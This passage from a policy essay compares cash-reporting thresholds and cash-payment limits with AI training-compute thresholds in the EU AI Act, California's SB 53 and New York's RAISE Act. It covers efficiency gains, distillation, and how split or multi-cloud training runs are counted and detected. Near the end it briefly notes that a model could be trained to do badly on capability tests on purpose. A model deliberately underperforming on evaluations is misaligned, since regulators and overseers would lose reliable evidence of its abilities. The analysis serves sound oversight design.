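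The case also gives a rough idea of how many threshold reports concern criminals. Of the 53,506 late reports, 1,656, or about 3 percent, related to money laundering syndicates that the federal police were investigating or to accounts connected with those investigations. The share may be lower for deposits made with a teller, since the machines' anonymity attracted launderers. Some of the other 97 percent may have involved crimes unknown to the police.

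### The European Union's €10,000 limit

From July 10, 2027, businesses in the European Union may not make or accept cash payments above €10,000 for goods or services. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, does not apply to sales between private individuals, so a person could still pay a neighbor €14,000 in cash for a van.

Countries can keep or adopt lower limits, but they must consult the European Central Bank before introducing new ones. Some countries already impose strict limits, according to Mondaq. Others have hardly any restrictions, according to European Consumer Centre Germany's *Cash Payment Limits in Europe*. The EU limit will therefore change little in a country like Italy, which already has a lower one, but much more in countries without a limit.

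The limit covers a single payment or several that "appear to be linked". If the builder pays the dealer €7,000 in March and €7,000 in April for the same van, the payments are clearly linked. The rule applies whatever the customer's reason for splitting the payment, so a dealer who accepts cash installments may break it even if nobody meant to avoid the limit.

But a dealer has to judge which payments are linked. If a customer buys a €7,000 watch in March and another in June, the two purchases may be unrelated. A bank's software can add up a day's deposits without anyone having to judge whether they are linked.

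A cash limit is also harder to enforce than a reporting duty. A bank usually gains nothing by hiding a customer's deposit, but a dealer and a customer may both benefit from an illegal cash sale, for example by leaving it off the books to avoid tax. If neither reports the sale, the authorities may never learn of it.

The regulation also introduces a report similar to the CTR. Customers may still deposit more than €10,000 in cash at a bank, but the bank must report the deposit to the national financial intelligence unit, whether or not it is suspicious. If the builder deposits his €14,000 to pay the dealer by transfer, the bank will have to report it. The article that sets the limit contains no exemption for supermarkets and other businesses that routinely deposit this much. Without one, European authorities could soon receive large numbers of reports on ordinary takings, as FinCEN does.

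The limit is not indexed to inflation, but the European Commission must report by July 2030 on whether to adjust it. Governments may suspend the limit temporarily if other means of payment become unavailable, for example during a nationwide failure of electronic payments.

### What happened when Italy changed its limit

Italy has changed its limit on cash payments often enough for researchers to study the effects. The limit was €1,000 from late 2011, rose to €3,000 in 2016, fell to €2,000 in 2020 and rose to €5,000 in 2023. As Giorgia Meloni's new government prepared to relax the rules, the Bank of Italy warned about the risks of an economy that relied heavily on cash, according to PYMNTS's *Italy’s Central Bank Clashes With Government Over Cash Policy*.

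Some research supported the Bank of Italy's concern. As described earlier, Russo found that households with self-employed members cut their cash spending more than others after the 2011 change. *Pecunia olet. Cash usage and the underground economy* (Giammatteo, Iezzi and Zizza, 2022) examined whether cash also helps businesses hide income. For each Italian province, it combined official estimates of how much firms underreported with data on cash transactions from the aggregate reports that banks file with Italy's financial intelligence unit.

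Provinces where people use more cash may have more tax evasion for other reasons, such as having more small shops. The researchers used two methods to isolate the effect of cash use. They used instrumental variables, which rely only on differences in cash use that come from an outside factor not otherwise connected with evasion. They also applied difference-in-differences to a change in the cash limit. According to La Piazza Rimini, this change was the increase from €1,000 to €3,000 under Matteo Renzi's government.

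Giammatteo and colleagues found that greater cash use and a higher cash limit each increased the hidden economy's share of economic output. They concluded that stricter limits are effective at reducing tax evasion.

The result is plausible, and it is stronger because two different methods support it. But the limit changed across the whole country at once, so the second method has to compare places where the change mattered more with places where it mattered less. If the places where it mattered more were already recovering faster from Italy's recession, for instance, some of the difference might have appeared anyway. Official estimates of underreporting are also uncertain because they try to measure what firms hide.

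The study provides much less evidence about a €10,000 limit. Raising the limit from €1,000 to €3,000 affects payments such as a €2,500 bathroom repair, which a plumber might offer to do more cheaply for cash. Far fewer household bills exceed €10,000. The EU limit is also mainly intended to stop money laundering and terrorist financing, rather than underreporting of income by people such as plumbers. There is some evidence that a low limit reduces tax evasion, but the Italian research gives little reason to expect a high one to do much.

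### Objections to cash limits

In 2019 the Australian government proposed banning cash payments of A$10,000 or more to businesses, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. The Senate dropped the bill in December 2020, so Australia still has only a reporting threshold.

Canada may follow the European example. Bill C-2, introduced in June 2025, would restrict cash payments of C$10,000 or more to businesses and charities (Fasken, *New Border Security Bill Aims to Expand and Strengthen Canada’s AML Regime*, 2025). The limit would cover a single payment or a series of related ones (Carters, *Bill C-12 and the Division of the Strong Borders Act*). The government later moved some of the bill's measures into a second bill, C-12, but left out the cash limit after hearing from civil liberties and charity groups (Miller Thomson, *Ban on large cash donations not included in Bill C-12*). C-12 has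 become law and raised the maximum penalties for reporting violations fortyfold. The cash limit remained a proposal (McCarthy Tétrault, *Canada’s AML reform advances*).

Reporting thresholds and cash limits raise different privacy objections. A reporting threshold lets the customer pay in cash but gives the government a record of the payment. A cash limit creates no report itself, but it pushes the customer to use a bank or card company, which keeps a record that investigators may obtain later. The EU regulation combines the two designs by barring the customer from paying in cash above the limit and requiring the bank to report him if he deposits the cash instead.

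Cash limits are harder than reporting rules on people without bank accounts. Someone without an account could still buy a €12,000 used car from a dealer in cash under a reporting rule, but would have to find a private seller under the EU limit. A €10,000 limit will rarely cause this problem, because few people without an account have that much cash. A €1,000 limit is more serious, because it can apply to a refrigerator or a month's rent.

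Bill C-2 would also prohibit certain institutions from accepting cash deposits from third parties, according to openparliament.ca's *Strong Borders Act*. A courier could no longer divide drug money among other people's accounts, and the bank would have less need to add up deposits by the person making them. The rule would have to allow employees to deposit their employer's takings. But it would directly address a common method of splitting cash without stopping anyone from buying a car with lawful savings.

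## Keeping a training-compute threshold up to date

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's is 10^26. The $10,000 cash threshold took decades to lose most of its value, but a compute threshold can go out of date within two or three years, because developers train larger models every year and need less computation to reach any given level of ability.

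### Why laws count computation

Training a model takes more compute when it has more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or is trained on more data. As training compute increases, models get better at predicting text at a fairly steady rate. Their practical abilities also improve, but less predictably.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, lists several other reasons to use compute. Compute can be measured without relying on judgment, and an outsider can check the figure afterwards, for instance from the chip hours a cloud company billed. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

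Developers can estimate training compute before they start training. For most language models it is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text in the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, tests this formula on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Both estimates are above the EU threshold and below the American ones.

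### The thresholds and who can change them

| Law | Threshold | Status in late 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 | Apparently the state legislature |

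President Biden's order of October 2023 was the first legal measure with a compute threshold. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. These figures were interim, and the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to update them "as needed on a regular basis". President Trump revoked the order before the Secretary had done so.

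Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and report incidents. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below the threshold that it finds equally capable. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

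The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The Commission adopts such an act itself, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act that year but seems to have left the threshold unchanged.

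In California, the Department of Technology must review the definition of a covered model every year, starting by January 2027. It can recommend changes, but only the legislature can enact them. Before New York's law took effect, the state revised it to bring it closer to California's.

### More models above the threshold

The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At 4.5-fold a year, a developer whose largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train would reach 10^26 about 18 months later.

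The first model above 10^26 in the database of Epoch AI, a research organization, was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports two models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25 by April 2025. It forecasts the totals below, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
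| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

For the forecast, they assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and divided the training portion among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. When they ran the method on 2020 to 2023, every actual count fell within its range, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to those same years. Epoch projects a similar number, about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but the two forecasts aren't independent, since both use Epoch's data.

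Other forecasts are much less certain. In Erben and colleagues' study, the forecast ranges for the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007. None of these figures is a count of regulated models, because the EU does not regulate a model that nobody offers there, and Epoch's database leaves out many less prominent models.

Still, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold is clearly rising, and much faster than CTR filings did. In Kumar and Manning's middle forecast, the number of models above 10^26 more than triples during 2026, while CTR filings took two decades to rise by 62 percent. FinCEN can also store millions of forms without reading them, whereas a regulator that wants to evaluate AI models properly needs experts to spend time on each one.

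### The same capability below the threshold

Rising prices push ordinary deposits over the $10,000 threshold, but they don't let a launderer move the same wealth in smaller sums. Better algorithms do let an AI developer reach the same capability with less compute.

If efficiency improves *g*-fold a year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. With a threefold yearly gain, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/27, or about 3.7 × 10^24, in three years. With a sixfold gain, it will take 10^26/216, or about 4.6 × 10^23.

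*The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of the real rate ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The law journal article cites a rate slightly below that range, a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Time until it drops below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 30 months |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 25 months |
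| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 7 months |

The highest rate is hard to believe over three years, since it would let a developer match a 10^26 model with less than 1/80,000 of the compute used to train Llama 3.1. But a single year at that rate would bring the compute needed to match that model well below the EU threshold.

The estimates vary so much partly because a clean measurement would require training very large models repeatedly, with and without each improvement, which Erben and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive. The result probably also depends on what researchers measure. A study of how well models predict text will miss gains from fine-tuning and other later steps, which can be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Breakthroughs also tend to come suddenly, so even a correct average might not help a regulator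 plan for next year.

Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP in 2026 because that is how much compute it takes to train a model with a worrying capability. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, by 2029 one company can build a model with that capability using 5 × 10^24 FLOP and never report it. Another company has to report a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, even though it is unremarkable and rivals passed that level years ago. Raising the threshold would exempt the second company but miss even more models like the first, while lowering it enough to catch the first would bring in a great many models like the second. Adjusting the CTR threshold for inflation is simpler because it only ever means raising the number.

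### Whether compute is a good enough proxy

As Kumar and Manning explain, the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds and argue that they should serve as an initial filter. The threshold picks out models that deserve a closer look, and other methods then determine how dangerous they are. On this view, it matters little that compute is a rough guide to danger, because if a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer has to do some extra testing and the regulator can then leave it alone.

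Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, thinks compute is too rough a guide to risk to justify a fixed threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between the two is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

The filter argument works for harmless models above the threshold but not for dangerous ones below it, because nobody examines those. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that smaller models can also set the frontier of what AI can do. Specialized models need especially little compute. When researchers changed MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

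A regulator can set a lower threshold for risky fields, as the US order did for biology. But it is hard to verify how much of a model's training data was biological, and some biological models need so little compute that a threshold would hardly restrict anyone.

Another objection is that, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing threshold counts the compute a model uses after training. Many models give better answers if they do more computation on each question, so a developer can train a smaller model and let it work longer. Running a model this way for millions of customers is expensive, so the problem is limited for mass-market products, but not for a small group willing to pay.

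A regulator could allow for later improvements by setting the threshold lower. If those improvements can be worth a 30-fold increase in training compute, a regulator worried about models at the 10^26 level would need a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24. That would cover far more models. At the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's data contained 19 models above 10^24 and four above 10^25.

Who is right depends on what the threshold is for. Erben and colleagues, whose study Heim co-wrote, ask whether regulators want to see new capabilities when they first appear or to cover every model that has a given capability. Compute is reasonably good for the first purpose. Developers have mostly used efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to spend less, so new general capabilities have tended to appear in models trained with a lot of compute. If a dangerous capability appears at 10^26 FLOP, the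 table above suggests that the government would have 15 to 25 months before developers could reproduce it below 10^25 FLOP, assuming efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year.

Hooker's criticism seems correct for the second purpose, because no fixed amount of compute corresponds to the same capability for long. Even the first purpose would fail if developers found most new abilities by improving existing models with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. But they reported that about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was used after the main training run to improve its reasoning, so the share of compute used at that stage may be growing.

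### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to raise the fixed threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In Kumar and Manning's middle forecast, however, developers release about 17 models above 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. On that forecast, a single increase would meet the aim for only about a year.

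Indexing works for mergers because the government publishes GNP, and anyone can reproduce the FTC's calculation. Some researchers have proposed a similar approach for AI, called effective compute. The law would set a threshold of, say, 10^26 FLOP at 2026 efficiency, and the number of actual operations needed to reach it would fall as algorithms improved. But there is no agreed way to measure the improvement. After one year, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency had risen threefold and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it had risen sixtyfold, so a company planning to train a model with 10^25 FLOP could not tell whether the law would apply. A falling threshold would also cover old models unless the law applied only to those trained after a certain date.

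The law could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. If the largest run had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In their middle forecast, this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is close to what Erben and colleagues wanted.

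A threshold set relative to the largest training run to date can only rise, so Erben and colleagues seem to overstate the worry that developers could not plan around it. A company that plans a run below the threshold will still be below it when the run finishes, unless the regulator corrects an earlier estimate. Their concern that companies might time or shape their disclosures to move the threshold is more serious, especially as many do not publish their compute at all. A relative threshold can also exempt a model from the rules merely because a rival has trained a much larger one, just as growth in GNP can exempt a merger that is no less harmful than before.

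A regulator with the power to amend the threshold can weigh both kinds of drift, but it might not use that power. The Treasury has been able to change the $10,000 threshold since 1972, and the Commission has been able to update the EU threshold since the AI Act became law. According to the law journal article, US agencies are more likely to review their rules when the law sets a clear interval. Erben and colleagues suggest a review every six months, which is about how long the compute for the largest models takes to double.

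A deadline would work better combined with the power to change the threshold, but California gives its department only the deadline, and the Commission has only the power. A law could require the regulator to decide by a fixed date each year whether to change the threshold and to publish its reasons. The review should include models below the threshold, because companies above it have a strong incentive to ask for an increase, while few are likely to lobby to be covered.

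Lawmakers can also add a cost test. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million and the price of compute then halves. A developer could now use up to 2 × 10^26 FLOP without being covered, so the cost test automatically raises the threshold as compute gets cheaper. This helps keep small companies exempt, but it also leaves more capable models uncovered and doesn't account for better algorithms.

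SB 53 instead places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That protects small firms, but a new laboratory with billions from investors and almost no revenue would also avoid those duties. The size tests for mergers have the same weakness with young technology companies. California reduces the problem by applying some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, to every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations.

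Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring what lawmakers care about. But a developer can't run the tests until it has trained the model, and there is no standard set of tests. Thorough testing is expensive, failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. These are good reasons to keep a compute threshold as the first step and then test the models above it.

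Capability tests could also catch models that a compute threshold misses. The Commission can already designate a model below the threshold, so it mainly needs a way to find candidates. To find large models whose developers had not disclosed their compute, Epoch AI searched public test results for scores at least as high as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could run the same search and examine any model that scored well even though its developer reported little compute. That would answer Hooker's objection better than changing the threshold, though it would miss models that nobody has tested publicly.

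None of these remedies would last if algorithms kept improving indefinitely. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case in which someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics chip. A threshold low enough to catch that person would apply to anyone with a gaming computer.

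## Counting compute when a training run is split

Developers usually train a model in several stages, so a law with a compute threshold has to define which stages count toward the total. They start with pre-training, a long run on a large amount of general data, and then improve the model with smaller rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on examples of a particular task. There is no agreed standard for measuring the total, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and the usual estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

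Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model and, four months later, another 3 × 10^25 to improve it. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above California's threshold of 10^26, but the model is below the threshold if the law counts only pre-training.

### What the laws add up

California's SB 53 counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward a single total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The vetoed SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have created a new covered model. That threshold would not have applied in the example, because the original model was too small to be covered.

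The EU also uses a cumulative total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Counts toward the EU total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other training of the model | Tests of the model that do not improve it |
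| Generating private training data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model whose answers this one learns from |
| | Research that only teaches the developer's staff how to train better |

The compute count starts with the large pre-training run and has no time limit. It includes the compute for everything the same developer does to the model afterwards, even after its release. The merger rule also adds up share purchases without a time limit.

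The AI Act is less clear about training after release. In its preamble, cumulative compute covers methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 the next year. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should keep monitoring compute throughout a model's life, which implies that this model has passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. The developer could reply that the later training doesn't count because it came after deployment. The Commission's reading makes more sense, because the model is equally capable whenever the training took place. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

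Erben and colleagues point out that developers now update models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified one. If the count never ends, a company that keeps improving an old model for years could eventually cross the threshold with a model that is no longer remarkable. It could then ask the Commission to lift the extra duties, so counting too much would mostly create extra paperwork.

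The developer has to estimate the total before pre-training starts and, if the estimate is above the threshold, notify the Commission within two weeks. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30 percent in the estimate, so a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 may actually use anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Unlike a bank, which can count a customer's cash to the dollar, a developer close to the threshold may not know which side it is on.

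### When another company continues the training

Suppose the developer sells its model after pre-training, and the buyer does the later training. SB 53 binds whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The buyer seems to fit that description better, since the seller never had a model above 10^26. But the buyer can calculate the total only if it knows how much compute the seller used.

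In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the change is significant. Under the guidelines' rough test, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third is about 2.7 × 10^25, so a buyer that used 3 × 10^25 to modify it would exceed that threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional cases.

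The test is relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. For example, training on an extra billion words takes about ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters. A fixed amount would therefore have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

However, the one-third test may leave a model above the threshold without any company having to report it. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The first company stayed below 10^25, and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so under the guidelines probably neither has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative, but it would have to find out about it first. It could close the gap by also giving the duties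 to any company whose modification first takes a model past the threshold.

### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model can learn much of what the larger one can do, with far less compute. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It then uses 10^24 FLOP to generate answers, which it keeps private, and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on them. Under the EU guidelines, generating the answers counts toward the smaller model's total but training the larger model does not, so the total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

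New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, took a different approach by also covering a model distilled from a covered model if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, the smaller model in the example cost about $7 million, so the act would have covered it. The revised version of the law may treat distillation differently.

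Adding the larger model's compute to the total for each model distilled from it would cover too many models, because even a small one that runs on a phone would be above the threshold. New York's cost test avoids this while still covering the most expensive distilled models, which are probably also the most capable. It seems a better rule than the EU's, although the dollar amount would need regular adjustment as compute gets cheaper.

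### When two cloud companies each hold part

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Suppose the developer in the first example rented chips from one company, North, for pre-training and from another, South, for the later training.

| Who | What it knows about | Total it can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| North | Its own chips | About 8 × 10^25 |
| South | Its own chips | About 3 × 10^25 |
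| Developer | Both parts, and that they trained the same model | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Regulator, if cloud companies report customers above 10^26 | Neither part | None |
| Regulator, if they report customers above 10^25 | Both parts | 1.1 × 10^26, if the two parts trained the same model |

Only the developer can be sure of a training run's total compute. Even a regulator with reports from both companies could not tell whether the developer had trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP or two smaller ones. This is a good reason for the AI laws to require the developer to count the compute, whereas the bank files the CTR.

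Cloud companies could still check what developers report. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify large customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers. These companies bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert those hours into total operations by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the customer used.

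Suppose North rented out 20,000 chips for 94 days, and each could perform 989 trillion operations a second. The customer used about 8 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at 50 percent of top speed, or 5.6 × 10^25 if they ran at 35 percent. North knows the number of chips, their top speed and the rental period from its bill, but it has to measure the percentage of top speed. It may also not know whether the customer was training a model or running a finished one for the public. North's records are therefore better for checking a developer's figure than for replacing it.

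Egan and Heim recognized that cloud companies would have to work with each other and the government to prevent evasion. They asked the government to explain how competitors could share information without breaking antitrust law. Reporting to a regulator would avoid much of that problem, because North would not have to tell South about its customers. The reporting threshold for cloud companies would have to be lower than the one for models. If a developer divides more than 10^26 FLOP between two companies, at least one of them must supply more than 5 × 10^25, so with a threshold at that level, at least one company would always have to report. The regulator could then ask the developer about the rest.

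In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. In September, it proposed that developers report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations. Neither proposal seems to have become a final rule, and both relied partly on the executive order that President Trump revoked. Reports from cloud companies would have missed developers that own their data centers, which is why Egan and Heim suggested that a reporting scheme might extend to companies' internal computing.

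### Which of the cash rules would work

A same-day total would not work for compute because training a large model takes months. At 50 percent of top speed, a developer would need about 2.3 million of the chips in the example to reach 10^26 FLOP in one day, but only about 23,000 to reach it in 100 days. A longer window, such as a year, would cover most pre-training but could still count later improvements separately, so the law should count compute over the life of the model.

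Banks also total cash by the person who brings it and by the person who receives it. Applying the first method to compute would mean totaling everything one customer rents, which would combine unrelated models just as a CTR can combine unrelated deposits. Compute should instead be totaled for each model, regardless of who paid for the chips.

The knowledge test for banks would suit cloud companies fairly well. A cloud company could be responsible for using its billing records to link a customer's accounts, just as a bank has to use the systems it already has. But the test would be too weak for developers, because a bank with poor records may have fewer reports to file, and a developer could avoid reporting in the same way. A developer plans its own training, so it should have to keep a running total of the compute it uses.

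The EU guidelines handle missing knowledge better. If a company modifying a model neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, its limit is a third of the legal threshold rather than a third of the original compute. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original developer actually used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the ordinary test would allow the company about 1.7 × 10^25, or five times as much. A company that doesn't know the original compute therefore faces a stricter limit, which gives it a reason to ask the developer.

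Splitting cash transactions can keep a duty to report from arising, but splitting a training run does not if the threshold applies to cumulative compute. There is therefore less need for an offense based on purpose, like the ban on structuring cash. A developer that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in ten jobs has to comply just as if it had used one, and a regulator does not have to prove why it used ten.

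Proving that a developer split a run to avoid reporting would be difficult, because developers also split training for ordinary engineering reasons. They stop a run when hardware fails and resume it later, change the data partway through, and rent chips wherever they are available. Like the shop owner who makes small deposits because of her insurance, a developer that moves to a cheaper cloud company halfway through a run has a reason unrelated to reporting.

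Purpose could still matter in borderline cases, such as when a developer sets up a second company solely to keep two parts of its training separate. The merger rule against avoidance devices would fit this case better than a felony, because it disregards the artificial arrangement. If lawmakers also wanted a criminal offense, they could require proof that the developer knew splitting was illegal, as the Supreme Court did in *Ratzlaf*. This requirement would hinder few prosecutions, since companies with the money for such a training run can also pay for legal advice.

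Reports of suspicion would be a useful supplement. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that detecting deliberately split training is probably practical. But even accurate detection would show only that several jobs belong together, not why the developer split them, and most flagged developers could have an ordinary explanation.

Most bank customers reported for structuring probably never get a chance to explain. But very few companies can train a model near 10^26 FLOP, so when a cloud company reports one of them, a regulator could ask the reported company to provide its running total of compute and the records behind it. The regulator should do this before imposing any penalty, which the IRS did not do in most of its structuring seizures.
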